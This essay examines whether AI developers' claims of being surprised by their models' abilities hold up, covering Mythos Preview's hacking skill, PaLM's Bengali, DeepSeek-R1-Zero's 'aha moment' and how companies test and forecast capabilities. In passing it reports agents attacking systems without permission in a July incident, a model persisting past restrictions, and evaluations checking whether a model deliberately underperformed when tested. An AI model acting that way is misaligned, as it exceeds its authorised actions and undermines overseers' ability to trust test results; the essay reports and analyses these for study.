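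Whether Mythos Preview received such training isn't public. If it did, "not explicitly" fairly describes how it learned to write exploits but is misleading about how it learned to find flaws. The claim can also become more definite as others repeat it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) states flatly that Anthropic did not train the model for this purpose, citing only Anthropic.

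Later models suggest that hacking skill depends a good deal on training choices and does not simply follow from general ability. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes open models trained specifically for security work, found their skill at hacking puzzles "highly sensitive to the post-training recipe". Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July, rivals Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on many evaluations. Opus 5 is weaker at attacking systems, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

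Breunig's argument only partly explains Mythos Preview. Its examples of coordination fit the July incident better than the April tests, in which Anthropic gave each copy of the model a different file to examine. It also doesn't show that anyone foresaw how strong the combined skills would be. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to play Go without a precise idea of how well it would play. Developers who train a model to write code and persist at tasks should expect it to get better at hacking, but they may misjudge how much better and how soon.

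The ability was not unique to Anthropic's model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for limited release through an existing access programme. Because two companies reached this level at nearly the same time, an accident in one training run is an unlikely explanation. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models with Mythos-level skill would be widely available in six to twelve months, a window that opened in late November.

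### What a model can do and what it does unasked

The July incident surprised people mainly because of what the agents did without permission. A developer can know that a model is able to break into a system and still be surprised that it tries. A developer can also be surprised by how well a model carries out an attack it was told to make, and only this second kind of surprise is about capability. Anthropic and AISI directed Mythos Preview to attack, so their results show its hacking ability but are poor evidence of whether it would attack unprompted.

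A model's behaviour can still distort measurements of its ability. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds, so its score may understate its skill. Persistence can raise a score. Breunig quotes an OpenAI post from July saying that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, while a newer one often kept trying. This is misbehaviour when the model should stop, but the same habit helps it finish a 32-step simulation. Mythos Preview was still making progress in AISI's simulations when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so its score also depended on how long the testers let it run.

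## How far to trust developers who say they were surprised

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to write exploits, because the company keeps its training data private. Google and DeepSeek made similar statements about earlier models, and researchers found ways to test those. Google's claim about Bengali was mostly wrong, while DeepSeek's claim about a model that learned to check its own work was partly right.

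### Google and Bengali

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* visited Google, which had just released its chatbot Bard. The reporter, Scott Pelley, said some AI systems were acquiring skills nobody expected. According to the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, he gave the example of a Google program that "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after a little prompting in Bengali, the program could "now translate all of Bengali."

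Pelley's claim was stronger than Manyika's. Manyika never said the model had seen no Bengali, though many viewers must have taken his remark as confirmation.

BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM, the language model underlying Bard. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper listed Bengali as 0.026% of PaLM's training data. She wrote that a model trained on Bengali will "quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali". PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so 0.026% is about 200 million. Another Google paper gives the share as 0.006%, or about 47 million tokens, perhaps because of a different counting method. Even if each Bengali word took five tokens, the lower figure would amount to about 90 novels.

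Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali and had said only that it did not train the model to translate or answer questions.

Post's reply leaves open whether PaLM's training data included translations by accident. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2022), had told a conference that the model "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), two of them Google researchers, later searched the training data. Their paper, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, reported 43,046 pairs of Bengali and English texts that appeared to translate each other. The automatic search made some errors, but it could also miss translations shorter than a sentence. They found such pairs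 for all 44 languages they studied and concluded that translation was not truly new to PaLM in any of them.

Pichai's statement was therefore false, although he may well have believed it. The study came out a year after his speech, and Google had not put the translations there on purpose.

| Version of the claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM was not trained to know Bengali | CBS narration, 2023 | False |
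| PaLM had never seen Bengali paired with English | Pichai, 2022 | False |
| PaLM can translate "all of Bengali" | Manyika, 2023 | Too vague to test |
| Google did not deliberately train PaLM to translate | Post, 2023 | Probably true |

The accidental translations helped models translate, but apparently less as the models grew. Briakou and her colleagues trained small models with and without them. In a model with 1 billion parameters, removing the translations, which made up only 0.5% of the training examples, cut the BLEU score for translating major European languages into English from 12.5 to 5.1. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. If that trend continued up to PaLM's 540 billion, the full model may have depended on them very little, but the team did not run the experiment at that size.

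Google's researchers had reason to be surprised by how well PaLM solved maths problems in Bengali. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) describes the model's accuracy in Bengali and Swahili as "surprisingly high". For the paper, Google had professional translators put 250 school maths problems into ten languages. PaLM solved 46.0% of them when it worked in Bengali and 46.4% when it worked in French, though its training data contained about 550 times as much French. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 solved only 6.4% in Bengali and 37.6% in French, so a model that did better in French would not necessarily do as well in Bengali.

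This claim, that PaLM could apply reasoning skills learned mostly in English to a language it had seen much less of, is narrower than the one made on television. GPT-2's French was also a precedent for PaLM's translation. French made up 0.025% of GPT-2's training text, almost exactly Bengali's share of PaLM's, and PaLM's training text was far larger.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "aha moment"

In January 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper about two reasoning models, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* that September. Developers had usually fine-tuned a model on worked solutions written by people before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage for the first model, R1-Zero, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

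At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as maths and programming. A program rewarded correct answers, and also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning in a separate section. It ignored what the reasoning said. As in the simplest form of reasoning training, the push on each answer depended on the gap between its reward $r_i$ and the average $\bar{r}$ for that question. DeepSeek also divided the gap by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the 16 rewards:

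$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

If only two of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If 14 are right, each right answer gets only about +0.4. The model therefore learns most from rare successes on hard questions.

R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and included more self-checking. DeepSeek tracked how often ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", appeared, and they became five to seven times as common.

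At one intermediate stage, the model broke off while solving an equation and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek commented that it was "also an aha moment for us". The line has been popular ever since, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) repeats it.

The printed extract gives less support than the comment suggests. After writing that it has had an aha moment, the model starts again by squaring both sides of the equation, as it did the first time. The extract ends before the model reaches an answer, so a reader can't tell whether the second attempt went better.

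DeepSeek also describes a sudden change in how often the model used "wait". The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the company doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Longer answers leave more room for the model to reconsider, so the company's own change may explain part of the spike.

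Other researchers then tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). Before any reinforcement learning, it wrote "Aha" and "wait" and proposed to verify the problem. R1-Zero did this more often, but the extra self-checking did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reviews attempts to reproduce the training on other models. In one attempt, the model showed self-reflection at "epoch 0", before its first pass through the training questions.

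The revised DeepSeek paper's explanation is that the base model had trained on a great deal of maths and code, and therefore on many examples of reasoning. Its training text also contained web pages with large numbers of answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include these deliberately. On this account, the pretrained model could already produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning made the good ones more common.

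The question is not quite settled. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" back through earlier stages of training and concludes that it was inherited from them. But it also cites a 2026 study reporting that self-verification emerged through reinforcement learning alone in a model with about a trillion parameters.

Rewarding only correct answers and a simple format still raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold, with no human-written solutions at that stage, and made self-checking much more common. But the evidence does not support the idea that the training created self-checking as a new behaviour at a particular moment.

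The result as a whole probably did not surprise DeepSeek either. The company had first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, and writes that promising results there let it scale up "confidently". OpenAI had announced o1, which also learned to reason by reinforcement learning, four months before. DeepSeek's researchers may have been charmed by the wording of one answer, or surprised during the earlier trial, but they seem to have expected the full run to work.

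### ChatGPT and the size of its audience

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview, and it reached a million users in five days. The Atlantic reported a year later that employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. They placed the bets before the launch, so the bets are better evidence of their surprise than their memories would be.

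Developers can be surprised by a model's popularity without being surprised by its abilities. In interviews with MIT Technology Review in early 2023, John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, said he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public. He also said that its raw abilities, as measured by standard tests, were not very different from those of earlier models. OpenAI had been selling programmers access to similar models for months. Sandhini Agarwal, another employee, said the staff worked with the models so much that they forgot how surprising they could be to other people.

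Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, later told the same magazine that he had not been sure ChatGPT was any good and had worried that people would find it boring. This comes closer to surprise about the model itself, but he mostly misjudged what users would enjoy.

Google's experience also suggests that the ability to hold a conversation was not new. In the May 2022 speech that included his remark about Bengali, Pichai introduced LaMDA 2, a chatbot he said could talk about any topic. This was six months before ChatGPT, and thousands of employees had already tried LaMDA 2's predecessor, but Google kept access limited. Like David Silver before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, OpenAI's staff knew their system well but badly misjudged how many people would care about it.

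### How memory hides surprise

People who know how something turned out tend to think they saw it coming, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published a classic test of this in 1975. Before Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

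If developers are prone to hindsight bias, they will under-report surprise. A researcher who gave a method a 20% chance of working may sincerely remember 50% after it works. Silver recalled doubting that a self-taught Go program had even a 50–50 chance of matching its predecessor. Hindsight bias would normally have raised the figure he remembered, so he may have been more doubtful at the time.

For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether developers were surprised when they never said what they expected. OpenAI's staff left no forecast of o3's score on the ARC puzzles. If asked today, many would probably remember expecting something like it, but that would be weak evidence that they had.

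Later experiments found that hindsight bias can shrink or even reverse when an outcome astonishes people, who then say they could never have guessed it. A developer's account of a shocking result may therefore exaggerate the shock. The bias affects only memory, so it can't explain a claim of surprise in a press release written the same week.

### Who gains from surprise

Surprising results bring attention to both companies and journalists. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied nearly 7,000 New York Times articles for a 2012 paper and found that readers were more likely to email the surprising ones. A story about a machine that taught itself Bengali will be shared more than one about a machine that learned some Bengali from web pages. Google also had a reason to impress viewers in April 2023, because Microsoft had put a chatbot in its own search engine two months earlier. Mitchell tweeted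 that belief in "magic" properties served Google's public relations.

Press coverage can also attribute outsiders' surprise to developers. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* says the inventors of systems such as ChatGPT are "baffled" by their abilities, but it quotes mostly academics and nobody from OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. In Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?*, Sébastien Bubeck, who was then at Microsoft, recalls nearly falling off his chair when GPT-4, a model trained by OpenAI, wrote code that drew a unicorn. His astonishment was probably real, but it doesn't show what OpenAI had expected.

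Saying that nobody taught a system to do something can also shift responsibility. In a 2008 experiment, David Lagnado and Shelley Channon found that people blamed someone less for a bad outcome that the person could not easily have foreseen. Bender told BuzzFeed News that companies should not be able to "displace that accountability to the so-called AI systems themselves". In a post quoted in Bjarnason's *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (2023), she also argued that a company makes its system's performance look surprising by keeping people ignorant of its training data.

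Even when it is true, the claim "we didn't train it to do this" makes a model look clever if the skill is useful. If the skill is dangerous, as in Anthropic's account of hacking ability, the claim makes the danger look like an accident.

Developers also have reasons to hide surprise. A company that admits it did not know what its model could do may worry regulators and customers, and some of its researchers would rather seem to have expected the result. Claims of surprise therefore deserve more trust when they go against the developer's interests, as with the AlphaGo Zero team's remark about ladders and the grokking team's story of a forgotten experiment.

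Critics have interests too, and Mitchell and Bender had both argued for years that companies overstate what language models can do. But readers do not have to trust their motives, because Google's own paper confirms that PaLM's training data included Bengali.

### Abilities that came late

People retell surprises and tend to forget disappointments. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research who were writing a chess program, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. Tesla began carrying paying passengers without anyone in the driver's seat in June 2025, in part of one city and with an employee riding along.

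Musk and his company knew more than outsiders because they were developing the system themselves, yet their predictions were still years too optimistic. They also had something to sell. A company gains by promising that an ability will arrive soon, and it gains again by saying it was surprised at how soon the ability came. Harmonic's guess of an Olympiad win in 2024 was also too optimistic, though by only a year.

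Suppose developers make 100 forecasts of when AI systems will gain particular abilities. Sixty are about right, 20 abilities arrive much sooner than predicted, and 20 arrive much later, so the developers are not biased in either direction. If journalists report all the early arrivals but only two of the late ones, 20 of their 22 stories (91%) will be about AI advancing faster than its developers expected. These numbers are invented, but research journals have a similar bias. Annie Franco and her colleagues followed 221 social-science studies from the planning stage and reported in 2014 that those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found nothing.

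The filter also affects experts' impressions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Scientific American that whenever his colleagues test for a new ability they can measure, they find it. Taken literally, this is wrong. GPT-3 could almost never spell a word backwards, and when BIG-bench came out, every model did badly on many of its tasks. Failed tests seldom make news, and developers often fix the weakness in a later model.

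The filter can't explain away a surprise when someone wrote down a forecast beforehand. The Hypermind forecasters published their MATH predictions in 2021, before anyone knew whether they would be too high or too low. Those predictions are much stronger evidence than a collection of famous surprises, but only about those forecasters, not about developers in general.

### A checklist for claims of surprise

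1. Did anyone record an expectation before the result? Look for a forecast, a bet or a design decision, and check who made it. OpenAI's staff bets on ChatGPT's users count for more than any later interview.
2. Was the skill in the training data? Ask separately about the subject, examples of the task, and deliberate training. PaLM had seen Bengali text and some translations of it, but Google had not set out to teach it to translate.
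3. Did anyone at the time predict it, or publish a smaller version of it? Hiroshi Yamashita's trend line makes it hard to say that AlphaGo came "a decade early", and GPT-2's French should have prepared people for PaLM's Bengali.
4. Who gains if people believe the claim? Give more weight to an admission that embarrasses the speaker. Where the speaker does gain, as Dario Amodei did from his story about GPT-3's unexpected programming, look for a second account, such as the Codex team's.
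5. What exactly was unexpected, and to whom? It could be that the ability existed, how strong it was, when it came, or how the public reacted. If the answer changes as the story passes from the developer to the press, go back to the earliest version.

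## Which forecasting and testing methods would have caught these cases

No forecasting or testing method would have caught every case from AlphaGo to Claude Mythos Preview. The table gives a rough judgement of five methods, assuming somebody had applied each one with the information available at the time.

| Method | Would have warned of | Would have missed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in scores | AlphaGo's win | o3 on ARC, Minerva on MATH | Anyone |
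| Adjusting for planned spending | AlphaGo's win, part of OpenAI's 2026 fall in loss | Chain-of-thought prompting, grokking | Mostly the developer |
| Small pilot runs | GPT-4's loss and programming score | Chain-of-thought prompting | The developer |
| Tests during training | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | GPT-3's programming | The developer |
| Elicitation after release | Chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3's web pages | Anything developers needed to know before release | Anyone with access |

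A sixth method, recording staff forecasts, measures surprise but does little to prevent it.

### Trends and the money behind them

The simplest method is to plot past scores against time and extend the line, as Yamashita did for Go ratings in 2011. It works only when the score is already moving. The best ARC scores had risen slowly for years, and extending that line would not have predicted o3's jump.

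Trends can also bend. Epoch AI has an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. After one year, a forecaster who had extended the slower line would have been behind by

$$\frac{14}{6} - 1 \approx 1.3 \text{ years}.$$

Larger jumps are common in the history of technology, at least where people have looked. AI Impacts checked 38 measures and found a jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them (53%). Twelve (32%) had a jump of more than a century's progress that still appeared when the researchers drew the earlier trend slightly differently. They had picked measures that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they call these rates a loose upper bound.

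Computer chess had no such jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress, and part of it came from the testers moving some programs to faster computers.

Ten years is a coarse threshold for AI today. Anthropic has withheld a model that was about seven months ahead of its trend. A developer who tests a model every six months needs to know how often jumps of a few months happen, and the AI Impacts figures don't measure that.

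Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to the news site Decrypt, Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed this to extra computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

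Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different emphasis. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of the models in five weeks. The October report had already said that AI was automating some parts of research, so the two accounts may not conflict. But the company offered both explanations after it had seen the scores, so neither is a forecast.

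If Google's October explanation is right, someone who knew its spending plans could have predicted at least part of Argon's lead. To make this adjustment, a forecaster asks how much of the past trend came from growth in effective computing power. If a score gained $g$ points a year while effective computing power grew $k_0$-fold, and the developer now plans a $k$-fold increase, the forecast is

$$g \times \frac{\log k}{\log k_0}.$$

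If scores rose 14 points a year while effective computing power grew ninefold a year, the formula gives a gain of about 22 points for a planned thirtyfold increase in computing power. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that effective computing power explains the whole trend.

The adjustment would have helped with AlphaGo, because DeepMind knew how many people and processors it had committed. It would not have helped with chain-of-thought prompting, which took very few resources to discover. Even insiders may not know the budget far in advance. OpenAI, for example, set its agents to work on the Millennium problems because of a rumour.

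### Pilot runs and tests during training

In a pilot run, a company trains small versions of a planned model and extrapolates from their results, as OpenAI did to predict GPT-4's loss and coding score. This is the most accurate method when the company knows which skill to test and the score changes smoothly with scale.

Extrapolating from small models can also get the direction of a change wrong. A team that tried chain-of-thought prompting only on small pilot models would have dropped the idea, because it lowered the models' scores. The smaller models' results on hindsight neglect would have misled OpenAI in the same way.

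Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, depended on a similar forecast. It called for tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power short of a dangerous level. In an October 2024 review on its policy page, the company acknowledged that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Staff could not confidently predict the buffer with their techniques, so they relied on observation and rough estimates. They thought the risk was minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

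Developers can also test copies of a model saved during training. Anthropic held its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview because of early signs in training, so this method gave some warning of the most worrying recent case. It probably would have shown OpenAI how o3 was doing on ARC, if the company ran the puzzles on those copies.

The tests must cover the right skill, and GPT-3's developers reported no programming test. They must also be frequent enough, since even a daily test could have missed AlphaZero's whole climb past Stockfish. Frequent tests would still give little warning of grokking. To anticipate it, a developer needs to track something inside the model that changes before its test performance does.

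An early copy may also understate what users will get, as AISI's first copy of Mythos Preview did.

### Looking again after release

Developers also need to keep trying new prompts and tools after a model's release. This is how GPT-3's users found chain-of-thought prompting, and how OpenAI found the two settings that raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Companies can be slow to adopt testing techniques that others have published. In the 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its safety tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several answers. Wei and colleagues had published chain-of-thought prompting more than two years earlier. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, but failure on a test without these techniques is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

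Any one of the strongest techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would have used up Anthropic's entire sixfold safety buffer without further pretraining.

### Staff forecasts and other predictions still open

A company could ask its researchers for probabilities before a training run ends, then score them. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On Olympiad gold, Yudkowsky's 16% forecast scores 0.71 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95.

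One event is little evidence of who forecasts well, but a company that trains several models a year and runs dozens of tests on each would soon have a useful record if it forecast the results. The record would also show which results had surprised its staff, without relying on their memories. No company seems to publish such forecasts routinely.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published on 16 October 2026, comes closest to showing what a developer's staff expect of its next model. The company polled its staff and the American public in August. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but differed sharply on what it would do next. The survey asked about AI in general, not about Anthropic's next model.

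The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The third forecast in the table comes from a simple model by METR. Noahpinion, an economics blog, describes the model in a post on AI self-improvement.

| Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Expected by 91% of the Anthropic staff who answered and 39% of US adults |
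| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median year 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century |
| AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks | By 2032, according to METR's model |

The first forecast will be hard to score, because people may disagree about whether a discovery is Nobel-level and how much of it was the AI's work. An early arrival could prove the second badly wrong, but nobody can confirm it for two decades. In the institute's 2022 contest, the superforecasters' median date for Olympiad gold was ten years too late. But the new milestone is much broader than one contest, so that error doesn't show that 2047 is also too late.

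### AI systems as forecasters

Companies could also ask AI systems what will happen next. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested six models with questions based on 4,760 advances in eight sciences, dated from January 2024 to March 2026. The main results cover advances that became public after each model's training data ended.

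Models were good at picking which of several plausible methods had worked. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right 49.1% of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date. The best of the six models scored 52.6%, below the 57% from always answering "no".

The models also predicted dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4 and almost three years for the older GPT-4o. In one case, GPT-5.4 predicted a result on safer opioid painkillers for November 2029, but it was already public in December 2025.

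Two features of the test make these results less damning. It includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for a result in 2028 would look late on average. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on yes-or-no questions about advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about. Those questions may depend on fine details of particular papers as much as on foresight. Wu and colleagues did not test the GPT-6 models or ask specifically about AI capabilities, so it is unclear how well the best current systems would forecast their successors.

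### How the companies allow for surprise

The three leading American developers used to promise tests at fixed steps in effective computing power. All three have since moved to more flexible rules:

| Company | Early numerical rule | More recent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test at every fourfold increase or every three months, with a sixfold buffer | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus extra analyses when a model is much more capable or risky |
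| OpenAI | Test at every doubling | Automated tests that can run often, and fuller assessment of new frontier models before release |
| Google | Test at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning | Regular early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level |

In 2024 Anthropic extended its three-month testing interval to six months because frequent deadlines had led teams to rush their tests. In the same revision it kept the fourfold step but dropped the sixfold buffer, judging the science too immature to support a precise number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, requires an extra analysis when the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed. It also requires one within 30 days of Anthropic judging that an internal model's risks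 from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models.

Both triggers assume that the company has already noticed the increase. A step in computing power has the advantage that staff can calculate it before they test anything, but testing at each step may still miss a sudden improvement. Three-digit addition improved sharply between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, and a fourfold rule would have required only one extra test between them, at about 52 billion parameters.

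The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous ability, including biological and chemical ones, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also promised to publish reports on how well its safeguards work. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critic found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards don't say how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

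Google has revised its framework more than once since May 2024. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four main areas of risk: biological, chemical and similar weapons; hacking; AI research; and harmful manipulation. Google's report on Argon examines whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. None of the early testing schedules addressed this problem, which would make any test unreliable, however often it was run.

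None of the recent rules seems to include a numerical margin. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

### Margins and pauses, or better tracking of investment

The case for safety margins and pauses starts from what companies failed to notice. Users found chain-of-thought prompting after GPT-3's release, and Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking when Mythos Preview arrived. On this view, a company that can't list its model's abilities should leave itself time to look for them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on risks could keep up.

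In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Johnson (2026) reports a six-week delay to its latest model in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

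GPT-3's users took about two months to find that having it work through problems step by step helped, so 60 to 90 days is a plausible length for a search. Before a release, though, only staff and invited testers have access to the model, so outside evaluators matter more than the exact number of days.

Amodei still considers stopping development altogether infeasible and undesirable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy promised a pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in its 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one careful company stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even the best practice Anthropic wants others to copy is "woefully inadequate".

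The opposing view is that anyone who tracked investment could have foreseen most jumps. Brundage argued this about AlphaGo, and Google's explanation for Argon supports it. Chess programs improved for 34 years without a single jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. If large gains follow large budgets, a government could watch the budgets and act when one grows unusually fast, without making every developer wait between models.

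This argument works best for predicting a model's overall strength. A regulator using it in 2020 could have predicted that GPT-3 would be much better than GPT-2, but not that it could write web pages. The argument also depends on information that outsiders rarely have. DeepMind kept its plans for Go private, and OpenAI committed 10,000 agents to a single problem within days. Tracking investment would therefore require companies to disclose large training runs and deployments before they start, and to report their spending afterwards.
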